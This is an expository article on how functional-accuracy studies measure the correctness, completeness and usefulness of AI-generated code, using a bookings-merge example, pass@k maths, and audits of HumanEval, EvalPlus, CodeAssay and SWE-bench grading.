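# Correctness, completeness and usefulness of AI-generated code: what functional-accuracy studies measure and miss

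## What correct, complete and useful mean for generated code

AI-generated code is program text that a language model writes in response to a request, usually one in ordinary English. It can be a single line that finishes what a programmer has started typing, or an application of many files. Most research on the quality of such code measures whether it passes a set of tests prepared in advance, which researchers usually call functional correctness. People who ask for code want it to be correct, but they also want it to include everything they asked for and to be useful to them. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviews 24 empirical studies and reports correctness, security, maintainability and complexity as the main outcomes. It does not list completeness among them, although it names the way people specify the task as one of the key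 influences on quality.

### From a request to a merged change

A language model writes text in small pieces, predicting each from everything before it. Because its training text includes a lot of source code, it can continue a request with a program that plausibly answers it. This process doesn't run the program. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models this way in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*. They wrote short descriptions of 38 existing projects, including a library for hiding messages inside other files, and had each model write a complete repository (the collection of files that makes up a project) in one pass, with no chance to test or repair it.

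A coding agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. The model reads the request, looks through the project's files, edits some of them and runs commands, such as the one that starts the project's tests. The output of each command goes back to the model, which uses it to produce the next step. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the budget runs out. An agent can therefore fix mistakes that a single pass would leave in, if a command it runs reveals them.

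In a shared project, the request is often an issue, which is an entry in the project's list of bugs and wanted changes. The answer is a pull request, a proposed set of changes. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes how a contributor makes the changes on a branch, an isolated line of work, and then proposes merging that branch into the main code. Automated checks, including tests and security scans, run on the proposal. Other people comment on it line by line, and the contributor revises it. Once the reviews and required checks are satisfactory, a maintainer (a person who decides what goes into the project) can merge it. So a change normally has to pass both automated checks and human review, which assess different things.

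### Specifications, tests and oracles

A specification states what a program should do. It may be a sentence in an issue, a list of requirements or a logical formula. Edsger Dijkstra, in *A position paper on Software Reliability*, described it as a contract between the programmer and the user. The contract fixes what running the program achieves but leaves open how. The user may rely on whatever is in the contract, and the programmer is not to blame as long as the program meets it. Nobody can say whether code is correct without knowing what it was supposed to do. Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, called a program by itself "no more than half a conjecture" and the specification the other half.

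Take a small example. A developer asks an agent for a function that merges overlapping time bookings, where each booking is a pair of hours, start and end. The developer adds that the function must reject any booking that ends before it starts. The agent writes this:

```python
def merge_bookings(bookings):
    merged = []
    for start, end in bookings:
        if merged and start < merged[-1][1]:
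            last_start, last_end = merged[-1]
            merged[-1] = (last_start, max(last_end, end))
        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
    return merged
```

The function goes through the bookings in the order it receives them. If a booking starts before the previous one has ended, the function extends the previous one to the later of the two end times. Otherwise it adds the booking as a new entry.

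The project has a test suite for this function, meaning a set of inputs with a check on each result. Its two tests check that the function returns [(1,5)] for [(1,3),(2,5)] and an empty list for an empty list. The function passes both. But when it receives the same two bookings in reverse order, [(2,5),(1,3)], it returns [(2,5)]. The booking from 1 to 3 starts before 5, so the function treats the two as overlapping, keeps 2 as the start time, and loses the hour between 1 and 2. The usual fix is to sort the bookings by start time first, which this version doesn't do.

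Whatever decides if an observed output is right is an oracle. In the two tests the oracle is simply a comparison with an answer that somebody wrote down. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978 and give it a formal definition. An oracle D is a function from a sequence of test activities (things a tester does to the program and things the tester observes about it) to true or false. It is a partial function, so it need not have a verdict on every sequence. They then posit a perfect oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer and which nobody actually has outside trivial cases. D is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, and complete if it accepts everything that is acceptable:

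- soundness: D(a) ⇒ G(a)
- completeness: G(a) ⇒ D(a)

Completeness in this sense is a property of the oracle, not of the code. An unsound oracle accepts faulty behaviour, and an incomplete one rejects correct behaviour. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls these mistakes a "miss" and a "false alarm". Barr and colleagues note that oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete. When no automatic oracle is adequate, the last resort is a person, who may know about unwritten expectations and norms.

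The expected answers in both booking tests are right, so this oracle makes no mistake where it gives a verdict, but it gives none on [(2,5),(1,3)]. The mistake comes when a grader, the automatic procedure by which a benchmark marks solutions, turns two correct verdicts on outputs into one verdict on the whole program. If the grader passes a solution that does not do the task, that is a false acceptance; if it fails a solution that does, that is a false rejection. These errors carry over to any score based on such verdicts, including pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated solutions passes all the tests.

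### The three properties and the ISO standard

Code is correct when it produces the specified output for every input its specification covers. It is complete when it does everything the requester asked for, whether stated or reasonably implied. It is useful when it helps a particular person achieve a particular goal with an acceptable amount of effort.

Some faults could count against either correctness or completeness. If someone passes the function above a booking from 5 to 2, it returns the booking unchanged, which could equally be called a wrong output or a missing feature. To separate the two, we can count a requirement that the code attempts but gets wrong against correctness, and one that it never attempts against completeness. By that rule, the missing sort is a failure of correctness, and the missing rejection of bookings like this one is a failure of completeness.

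Software engineers had terms for these qualities long before language models. Standard 25010 (ISO/IEC, 2023) lists nine characteristics of product quality. Functional suitability is the one that concerns what the software does, and its three parts are functional correctness, functional completeness and functional appropriateness. A companion standard, 25023, covers measurement, and the January 2026 draft of its new edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) gives a formula for each part. The last column below applies those formulas to the bookings function.

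| Property | Nearest part in the standard | Draft measure | Bookings function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Functional correctness: accurate results when intended users use the product | 1 − (incorrect functions ÷ functions considered) | 0, or 1 if the tester trusts the two tests |
| Completeness | Functional completeness: functions that cover all specified tasks and users' objectives | 1 − (requirements not implemented ÷ requirements specified) | 1/2 |
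| Usefulness | Functional appropriateness: functions that help people accomplish specified tasks and objectives | functions traceable to requirements ÷ functions considered | 1 |

The correctness figure can move from one end of the scale to the other depending on how thoroughly the tester looked. The draft warns that the value of any of its measures depends on how adequate the test cases are, and on whether they cover exceptional conditions as well as normal ones. It also includes a separate measure, functional accuracy, which is the share of test cases that a given function gets right. An image classifier that mislabels 10 pictures out of 100 scores 0.9, and the bookings function scores 1. This measure is the closest to what benchmarks use. Pan and colleagues, for instance, define functional correctness as the share of functional tests that a generated application passes.

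The standard's definition of completeness covers the intended users' objectives, whether or not anyone specified them, but the formula in the draft counts only specified requirements. A product could therefore score 1 and still leave out something its users need.

Appropriateness is a poor measure of usefulness. Suppose the project already has a function that merges bookings. The new function is still traceable to the request, so it keeps its perfect score, although the developer now has a duplicate to read, test and maintain. Usefulness is closer to what ISO and IEC call quality-in-use, which has its own standard, 25019. ISO/IEC (2023) defines quality relative to a context of use: the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings. arc42's *ISO 25019* lists the three characteristics of quality-in-use as beneficialness, freedom from risk and acceptability.

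Even this needs some adjustment for generated code, because its users include both the people who run the finished program and the developer who asked for the code and has to check it, fit it into the project and change it next year. Unlike the office staff who book the rooms, the developer will notice that the project contains two merging functions.

### Omissions in the code and gaps in the request

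"Incomplete" can describe two different situations. In one, the code omits something the developer clearly requested. The developer asked for code that rejects bookings that end before they start, but the agent's code accepts them. Anyone who compares the code with the request can find the fault, but nobody wrote a test for it.

The developer never mentioned bookings that only touch, such as (1,3) and (3,5). Should these become (1,5) or stay as they are? The agent's version keeps them apart. Had it written "<=" instead of "<" in the fourth line, it would have joined them. Either version satisfies the request. If the purpose is to show when a room is occupied, joining them makes sense, and if each entry is a meeting with its own host, it may not. This is a gap in the request, and the most careful comparison of the code with the request will not settle which version the developer wanted. (There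 is another gap in the word "reject", which could mean stopping with an error or quietly leaving the booking out.)

It is not always clear whether a request implies a requirement or leaves it open. A reasonable test is whether competent colleagues would agree on the answer without asking. Nobody stated that the bookings might arrive out of order, but few programmers would think a merging function could ignore this unless somebody had promised them a sorted list. They would probably disagree about whether to merge two bookings when one ends exactly as the other begins.

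Dijkstra assigned blame along similar lines. If a program does not meet a clear specification, its designer is at fault. If it meets a clear specification that describes a clumsy or barely adequate tool, the specification is at fault. If the specification is ambiguous, designer and user share the blame, since both should have noticed. Dijkstra wanted to keep the question of whether a program meets its specification strictly apart from the question of whether people have used it adequately, because mathematics could in principle settle the first, while the second was nearly always "too vague to be amenable to scientific treatment". *Engineering and Software Engineering*, a reply written some twenty years later, rejects this separation and holds that software is inseparable from the part of the world it deals with. The example of the touching bookings somewhat favours the reply, at least for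 everyday requests, because the specification is unfinished and only knowledge of what the calendar is for can finish it. The 2026 ISO/IEC draft similarly concedes that it is very difficult to specify all stated and implied needs at the start of development. It advises revising the requirements and measuring again as work proceeds.

A gap in the request can also distort a measurement. Pan and colleagues normally gave each model the module and package names that their tests relied on. They also tried leaving the names out, but only for GPT-5.2 on the message-hiding library, and the score fell from 0.67 to 0.17. When they inspected the failures, they found that the drop came mainly from mismatched names and entry points, not from failures to do what the description required. A hidden test that expected (1,3) and (3,5) to merge would wrongly reject code in the same way.

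### How each property can fail alone

The agent's bookings function passes all its tests, but it fails on correctness because it loses an hour when the list is out of order, on completeness because it accepts bookings that end before they start, and on usefulness because it duplicates code the project already had. Code can have one of these failures without the others.

Suppose first that the project has no merging function, and that the agent adds the rejection but still does not sort the bookings. The code is then complete but incorrect, though it may be useful. If the bookings always come from a database that returns them in order of start time, the developer gets right answers, at least until somebody calls the function from elsewhere.

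If the agent sorts the list but leaves out the rejection, the merging is correct but the code is incomplete. Whether the omission matters to the developer depends on the rest of the system. If a booking form already rejects backwards times, for example, the omission is harmless for now.

Finally, the agent may write code that sorts the list and rejects backwards bookings in a project that already has a function for this. The new code is correct and complete, but the developer should delete it and call the existing function. If the two functions behave identically, tests that check only outputs won't reveal the problem, so someone has to know that the existing function is there.

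## Scoring single functions with unit tests

At first, researchers graded generated code by comparing its text with a human-written reference. They usually used BLEU, a machine translation score from 2002. It depends on how many short word sequences in the generated text also appear in the reference, with a penalty for text that is too short. For code, the words are names, operators and brackets.

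### From comparing text to running code

Similar text is a poor sign of similar behaviour. The agent's bookings function needs only a sort to merge correctly, so its text almost matches that of a correct version. Renaming every variable in the correct version would lower the match much more without changing the program's behaviour. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes a function that should return the mean of an array and has a BLEU score of 95.47 out of 100, even though it returns the wrong variable.

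They proposed a measure better suited to code, a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df

The second part is BLEU with keywords such as "return" weighted five times as heavily as other words. The third compares the nested grammatical structure of the two programs, and the fourth compares which variables get their values from which. These additions help, but in one of Ren and colleagues' worked examples, a Java function with a missing closing brace still scores 69.73, although it would not compile. They knew that the code could be run and its outputs compared, but thought this impractical because every programming language would need its own set-up, compiler and computing resources.

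Later studies found problems with scoring code by its textual similarity to a reference solution. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022) had developers rate the helpfulness of generated snippets from 0 to 4 and compared the ratings with six similarity measures, including BLEU and CodeBLEU. On a set of Python one-liners, a difference of less than five points on any of the six measures did not reliably show which of two models the developers preferred, yet published papers had claimed superiority based on smaller differences. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) found that BLEU could rank models in the wrong order. On their hardest problems, the small GPT-2 had a BLEU score of 30.2 and the larger GPT-Neo 29.3, although GPT-Neo solved nearly three times as many problems across the whole benchmark.

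Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that generated code should be judged by running it, because developers already judge code this way. They counted a sample as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, which are small tests of a single piece of a program.

### HumanEval, MBPP and APPS

Three benchmarks from 2021 set the pattern for this kind of study.

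| Benchmark | Tasks | Tests per task | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 7.7 on average | The first line of a Python function and a short description, often with examples |
| MBPP | 974 | 3 | A request, usually one sentence, and the three tests |
| APPS | 10,000 | 21.2 on average in the half used for testing | A problem from a programming website, about 290 words long |

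Chen and colleagues built HumanEval to test Codex, an OpenAI model whose descendants powered the GitHub Copilot assistant. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had been trained on much of GitHub, where solutions to many existing problems were public. One task is to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from zero, so that [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12. Codex passed the tests on about 17% of its attempts at this task, compared with 90% when the task was to add one to every number in a list and 0.5% when it was to decode a string whose characters had been rotated in groups of three.

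MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) came from Google. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, asked workers with basic Python knowledge to write each problem statement, a solution and three tests. The prompt included the tests, so the model could write code to fit them. One task asked for a function that recognises Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63 and so on), and the only Woodall number in the tests was 383. The model's function returned true for 383 and false for everything else. Such cases were rare, but weak tests were a wider problem. Another task asked for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character, and every sampled solution removed all occurrences. They all passed because no test string contained the character more than twice.

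Austin and colleagues then wrote harder tests for 50 of the tasks. The model had solved 33 of them by the original tests but only 29 by both sets, which suggests that about 12% of its apparent successes were wrong programs that the original tests had accepted. Unclear requests and faulty tests also lowered scores. After the researchers edited these in a set of 100 tasks, their largest model solved 79 instead of 63.

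APPS has more tests, but some of its problems have only two, and a few of those accept only "YES" or "NO" as an answer. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand every GPT-Neo solution that had passed on problems with two or three tests. Of the 12 that passed two tests, 8 were wrong, as was 1 of the 6 that passed three. The researchers put the false positive rate below 1% because they divided by the hundreds of problems the model had not really solved. That is a fair estimate of how often a wrong solution passes, but somebody reading a score wants to know how many of the passing solutions are correct, and on the two-test problems only a third were.

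### Estimating pass@k

A model can give a different answer each time it receives the same request, so researchers have to decide how many attempts to allow. The pass@k metric allows k attempts and counts a problem as solved if at least one passes the tests.

Suppose a model writes n samples for a task and c of them pass. Now choose k of the n at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do this, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In C(n−c, k) of them, every chosen sample is one of the n−c failures. The ratio of these two numbers is the chance that all k fail, so

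pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark score is the average of this over all tasks. With 10 samples, 3 of which pass:

- k = 1: 1 − C(7, 1) / C(10, 1) = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30
- k = 5: 1 − C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.917

If fewer than k samples failed, every possible choice includes a pass and the estimate is 1.

Chen and colleagues show that substituting the observed pass rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives a biased estimate of pass@k. In this example, the shortcut gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.832. The observed rate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but because (1 − p)⁵ is a convex function of p, these errors do not cancel, and the shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. The formula above avoids the bias because any k of the n samples are themselves k independent attempts by the model. One could also generate just k samples and check whether any passes, but the result would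 vary a lot from run to run, so Chen and colleagues generated 200 samples per task to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

In the example, raising k from 1 to 5 triples the score without improving any program. A developer who receives five samples has a 0.917 chance of getting at least one that passes. If the developer can't tell which samples pass and picks one at random, the chance of picking one that passes is still 0.30. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as evaluating the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that knows the tests.

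"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports results for a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. With one sample per task, the model solved 37.7% of HumanEval. With 100 samples per task, at least one passed on 77.5% of tasks, but picking the sample with the highest average probability per token, without using the tests, solved only 44.5%. Most of the benefit of repeated sampling therefore depends on already having good tests to pick out a correct sample.

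A model can write some of those tests itself. *CodeT* (2022) used model-written tests to choose among samples, and gained 7.4 percentage points on the introductory APPS problems but made no significant gain on the competition-level ones. In *Route-Align-Verify for Functional Correctness in Code Generation*, Zhou, Meng and Liu (2026) raised a small model's score from 82.8% to 89.1% on the cleaned-up version of MBPP, partly by generating several candidates and keeping the one that passed the most of MBPP's visible tests. They call the result pass@1 because the system submits one program per task. Without the selection step, their changes to the prompts and the training brought only a modest gain, so a developer who doesn't have such tests should expect less improvement.

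### Early studies of Copilot and ChatGPT

Yetiştiren and colleagues used HumanEval to compare three commercial assistants. *Discriminating Human-authored from ChatGPT-Generated Code Via Discernable Feature Analysis* (2023) reports their finding that ChatGPT produced correct code for 65.2% of the tasks, GitHub Copilot for 46.3% and Amazon CodeWhisperer for 31.1%.

Some early studies graded answers as correct if they passed every test, partly correct if they passed some, and incorrect if they passed none. The middle grade is hard to interpret. Suppose the bookings function had two more tests, one with the bookings out of order and one with a booking that ends before it starts. The function would pass two of the four tests and count as partly correct, but the grade would not distinguish the failure that is an error from the one that is an omission. A program that always prints "NO" would get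 the same grade on many yes-or-no problems. Partial credit can also make a model look much better than it is. On the introductory APPS problems, GPT-Neo passed 14.7% of the tests on average but fully solved only 3.9% of the problems.

Gəruslu and colleagues found in their review that correctness varied across studies, and that differences in datasets, tasks, metrics and methods made the results hard to combine. Even the same assistant can get different scores on the same benchmark. ChatGPT scored 65.2% on HumanEval in one study but 73.2% with the original tests in Liu, Xia and colleagues' *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), presumably because the version, prompt or settings differed. So no single accuracy figure from these years applies to ChatGPT or Copilot in general.

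### EvalPlus and the missing tests

Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in how many wrong answers HumanEval's own tests let through. Their system, EvalPlus, adds tests in four steps.

1. ChatGPT receives the reference solution (the human-written answer that comes with the task) and some existing test inputs, and writes about 30 new inputs meant to be difficult.
2. A program makes small random changes to these inputs according to their type. It adds or subtracts 1 from a whole number, for example, or removes, repeats or alters an item in a list. This yields about 1,000 more inputs per task.
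3. Assertions that the researchers wrote by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks filter out inputs that the function was never meant to handle.
4. The grader runs the generated code and the reference solution on every remaining input, and fails the code if any output differs.

The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1, or about 80 times as many. (Chen and colleagues had counted 7.7 in the original.)

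This procedure could easily expose the bookings function's failure to sort. Starting from the test input [(1,3),(2,5)], lowering one number by 1 twice produces [(1,3),(0,5)]. A version that sorts returns [(0,5)], but the agent's version returns [(1,5)], which omits the hour from 0 to 1. The function also fails to reject backwards bookings, but the procedure would miss this if whoever wrote the assertions regarded such bookings as invalid input, because the third step would remove the inputs that could reveal it.

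Nearly every score fell across the 26 models. The largest falls, as a percentage of a model's original score, were 19.3% for pass@1, 24.9% for pass@10 and 28.9% for pass@100. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, fell from 88.4% to 76.2% with one answer per task.

The order of the models changed as well. With the original tests, ChatGPT and WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied at 73.2%, ahead of Phind-CodeLlama at 71.3%. With the extra tests, Phind-CodeLlama led with 67.1%, followed by WizardCoder-CodeLlama with 64.6% and ChatGPT with 63.4%. This seems more serious than the general fall in scores, because readers could still use the benchmark to choose a model if weak tests inflated every score equally.

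EvalPlus takes its expected outputs from a reference solution, so a mistake in the reference can carry over into the tests. Liu and colleagues reimplemented all the references and found 18 defects in the originals, affecting 11% of the problems. Ten were logic errors, five were unhandled edge cases and three were solutions that ran too slowly. One date-checking function rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, and none of the original tests detected the error.

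### Planting faults to check the tests

EvalPlus found weak tests by trying them on wrong answers from models. Mutation testing, an older method, does not need wrong answers. It makes many copies of a correct program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. (EvalPlus also "mutates", but it changes the inputs rather than the program.) *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) gives the usual definitions. A test suite kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant, and the mutation score is the percentage of mutants killed, excluding those that behave like the original.

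Take a corrected bookings function, with the sort added, and the two original tests. Here are three mutants:

- Replacing "max" with "min" makes the function return [(1,3)] for [(1,3),(2,5)], so the first test kills this mutant.
- Removing the sort gives back the agent's faulty version, which passes both tests and survives.
- Replacing "<" with "<=" joins bookings that only touch. This one survives too, although the developer never said whether touching bookings should be joined, so it may not be a fault at all.

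The suite's mutation score is one in three, even though its line coverage is 100% because the first test alone runs every line of the function. Line coverage is a common measure of how thorough tests are, but it only measures whether each line runs, not whether the tests check what it does.

No test can kill a mutant that behaves exactly like the original, and no general procedure can identify all such mutants. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) treats their share as negligible in practice and leaves them in the count, which makes the score a little too low.

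Liu and colleagues also compared these ways of judging tests. They added a few tests per task to HumanEval's own, chosen by a different criterion each time, and regraded GPT-4. Tests chosen to match the full set's branch coverage (which paths through the code they run) lowered its score from 88.4% to 86.0%, and tests chosen to catch the same planted faults (mutants) lowered it to 82.9%. Tests chosen because they had caught other models' wrong answers lowered it to 78.7%. That is close to the full set's 76.2%, with only about 14 tests per task, so the choice of tests mattered much more than the number. Planted faults were a better guide to choosing tests than coverage, and real mistakes by other models were better still.

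*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Python tasks in ten categories from text processing to databases, combines mutation testing with a human audit. A model receives half of each task's tests and may revise its answer once if it fails them. The other half stays hidden and determines the grade. Before any grading, a team member who had not written the tasks looked for flaws in each one by attacking the reference solution, checking for requirements missing from the description, and trying to write incorrect programs that would pass the tests.

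The detailed records cover the first 138 tasks, of which 87 had at least one defect. For 59 tasks, the auditor could show a wrong solution that passed the tests. For 28, the tests required behaviour that the description did not mention. The team repaired what it could and dropped three tasks. With 50 tasks added later, the benchmark now has 185.

To see how much this mattered, Siddeeq and colleagues graded 1,890 existing model-written programs for 135 of the tasks with the tests from before and after the audit. The verdict changed for 170 programs, or 9%. Of these, 83 passed the old tests but failed the new ones, and 87 did the opposite. The overall pass rate hardly moved, from 91.0% to 91.2%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. They did not cancel out for each model separately, and the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

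The 87 programs that gained a pass may overstate how often the old tests were unfair in practice. Some may have failed the old tests only because the models worked from the repaired descriptions. This is less likely to explain the 83 programs that lost a pass.

Even after the audit, the tests ran 98.5% of the statements in the reference solutions but detected only 82.6% of 4,008 mutants. The hidden half of the tests, which determines the grade, detected 74.8%. Some of the surviving mutants must be harmless because they behave like the original code, but the team did not try to identify them. How much passing a limited set of tests should raise confidence in a program is a separate question of probability.

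### Function-level scores in late 2026

On CodeAssay, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each solved 183 of the 185 tasks. They missed different pairs of tasks, so the benchmark gives no basis for preferring either model. It still clearly separates weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini, which scored 77.3%.

The older benchmarks have even less headroom. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), which reviews 628 studies and adds new experiments, describes HumanEval and MBPP as saturated. HumanEval+, the version with the EvalPlus tests, is described as near its ceiling for the strongest models and probably contaminated, meaning that models have likely seen its tasks in training. These problems affect research findings as well as model rankings. Kadam tested techniques for improving the quality of generated code, such as feeding a code analyser's complaints back to the model, and found that some of them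 reduced correctness on HumanEval+ by up to 9.94 percentage points. On contest problems published after the models' training had ended, no technique made a clear difference. The harm may therefore be specific to HumanEval+, and a researcher who used only that benchmark would not have known this.

Function-level tasks are still useful for comparing small models without much compute, as Zhou and colleagues do, and as material for other experiments. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) starts with HumanEval and MBPP tasks, asks a model to revise its code over several turns of conversation, and grades the results with the EvalPlus tests. The tasks are also small enough for one person to check a reference solution line by line, which is how Liu and colleagues and Siddeeq and colleagues could find so many faults in the graders. A model that often fails to write a short function from a clear description is unlikely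 to do well on larger jobs. A high score is much weaker evidence about those jobs, because the model is usually given the function's name and inputs and has no existing project to search, so it never has to discover that somebody has already written a function for merging bookings.

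## Repository benchmarks and the audits of their grading

An agent in a real project has to find the relevant code before it can change anything. To test this, Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 popular open-source Python projects. Its tests come from the same history. Developers wrote them to check one particular fix and had no reason to consider other ways to fix the same problem.

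### From a resolved issue to a graded task

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how a task works.

1. The benchmark's builders take an issue that developers have already resolved with a merged pull request, which must include tests.
2. They restore the project to its state just before that pull request.
3. The agent receives the old code and the text of the issue. It does not see the tests or the human fix, which serves as the reference solution.
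4. The agent edits the code. Researchers call the resulting set of edits a patch.
5. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed with the human fix, so they check that the patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

The agent solves the task only if its patch passes every test in both groups.

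In one of the better tasks, a user of sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, reported that the function kernS crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The fail-to-pass test calls kernS with the same text and checks that it returns the right expression, so any agent that properly fixes the crash should pass.

Other tests depend on decisions that never appear in the issue. A user of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, pointed out that one function ignored its "copy" argument. While discussing the pull request, the developers decided to phase the argument out. Their test therefore checks for a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature will be removed) with specific wording, so an agent that only made the argument work would fail.

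### The Verified subset

OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks for such problems. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how far the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any one of them gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vagueness and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% in all. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Part of this rise came from a larger share of easy tasks, but agents also did better on tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones.

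The screening mostly looked for tests that reject valid solutions. Developers rated every task for this problem, but they could report tests that accept invalid solutions only in an open comment field. Missing tests are also hard to notice by reading the existing ones.

The tasks left after screening are mostly small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the screeners expected 39% of them to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% to take less than an hour. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and 87% are bug fixes. So even with perfect grading, a high score would mainly be evidence of skill at small, clearly described repairs in well-known Python projects.

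### Wrong patches that pass

Several teams have looked for incorrect patches among those that SWE-bench marked as passed. The simplest method is to read the patches. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) did this in *SWE-Bench+*, comparing each passing patch from one agent with the human fix.

Other teams ran additional tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, first ran the projects' existing tests, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. They then used their tool PatchDiff, in which a language model writes tests that pass with the human fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, also had a model write extra tests and checked by hand any that gave different results for the two patches.

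Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a method close to mutation testing in *SWE-ABS*. They wrote tests for code that the original tests never ran, had a model produce plausible but wrong patches, and strengthened the tests until those patches failed.

| Study | Passing patches examined | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 from one agent, on the full SWE-bench | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents, on Verified | About 11%, partly extrapolated |
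| Yu and colleagues, *UTBoost* | 584 on the 26 Verified tasks where they had found tests missing | 16% |
| Yu and colleagues, *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 from the 30 leading agents, on Verified | 20% |

These percentages measure different things. The UTBoost figure covers only tasks with a known gap in their tests, not the whole benchmark. The same team also found gaps in the tests for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark. One Lite task, from the plotting library seaborn, requires a curve-fitting function that handles missing data. The original test used data with missing values in both x and y. An agent's patch passed that test but stopped with an error when only x had a missing value.

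UTBoost also found faults in the SWE-bench software that searches test logs for text patterns to identify which tests passed. When Django's log spread one test over two lines, the software recorded the phrase "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Such faults had put errors into the test lists of 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. Correcting them exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passed. Adding the extra tests brought the total to 169 across 45 leaderboard entries. The scores changed little, but the leading agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, level with the runner-up.

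Wang and colleagues estimated that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. When they ran each project's full set of tests, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed. PatchDiff then found that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the human fix in at least one test. A difference is not necessarily a fault, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and could not decide about the other 51. They reached the 11% by extrapolating from the 22 and adding wrong patches that only the full test run had caught. If every undecided patch were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

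Most of the undecided patches involve gaps in the request. One issue concerned a crash in matplotlib, a plotting library, when users tried to save a figure object to disk. The human fix keeps the figure's canvas available after the user reloads the figure, while the agent's patch leaves it empty. It is unclear from the issue which behaviour the user needs. The project's maintainers could probably clarify this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has asked maintainers to review AI-written patches.

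About half of the 22 clearly wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else. In one sympy task, the program wrongly rejected a point with real coordinates as imaginary. The agent's patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates in the mode where the error occurred. This fixed the error, but the program then also accepted points with imaginary coordinates in that mode, which it was supposed to reject.

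Stronger tests can also be too strict, which could affect the 20% in *SWE-ABS*. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of several benchmarks, notes that the SWE-ABS team found new tests tied to details of the human fix in 53 of the 500 tasks. The team revised these tests before counting. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, the *SWE-ABS* (2026) conference slides classify 46 as having logic errors, 29 as incomplete fixes, and 25 as mishandling data types or boundary cases. They classify none as a valid patch that the new tests wrongly rejected. This is surprising, because Wang and colleagues could not decide about two-thirds of their sample. The SWE-ABS raters may have been more willing to treat the human fix as the specification, in which case 20% is too high.

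*SWE-Bench+* lowered an agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, but weak tests account for only part of that drop. The original score counted 286 patches. Aleithan and colleagues excluded 35 because they could not confirm from the logs that every test had passed, and another 82 because the issue or its comments already contained the solution. Brand and Denain object to the second exclusion because real bug reports often suggest a fix, and a developer would use it too. Removing only the 78 patches that Aleithan and colleagues attributed to weak tests from the 251 confirmed passes lowers the score from 10.9% to 7.5%.

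Even some of those 78 may be right. In one example, the agent had to make a set reversible. Aleithan and colleagues called its patch wrong because it reversed only the keys of the underlying dictionary, but reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse order anyway.

### OpenAI's audit of Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) looked mainly for the opposite error, correct patches graded as failures. The audit covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had solved inconsistently or never in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

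They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for features that the description never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

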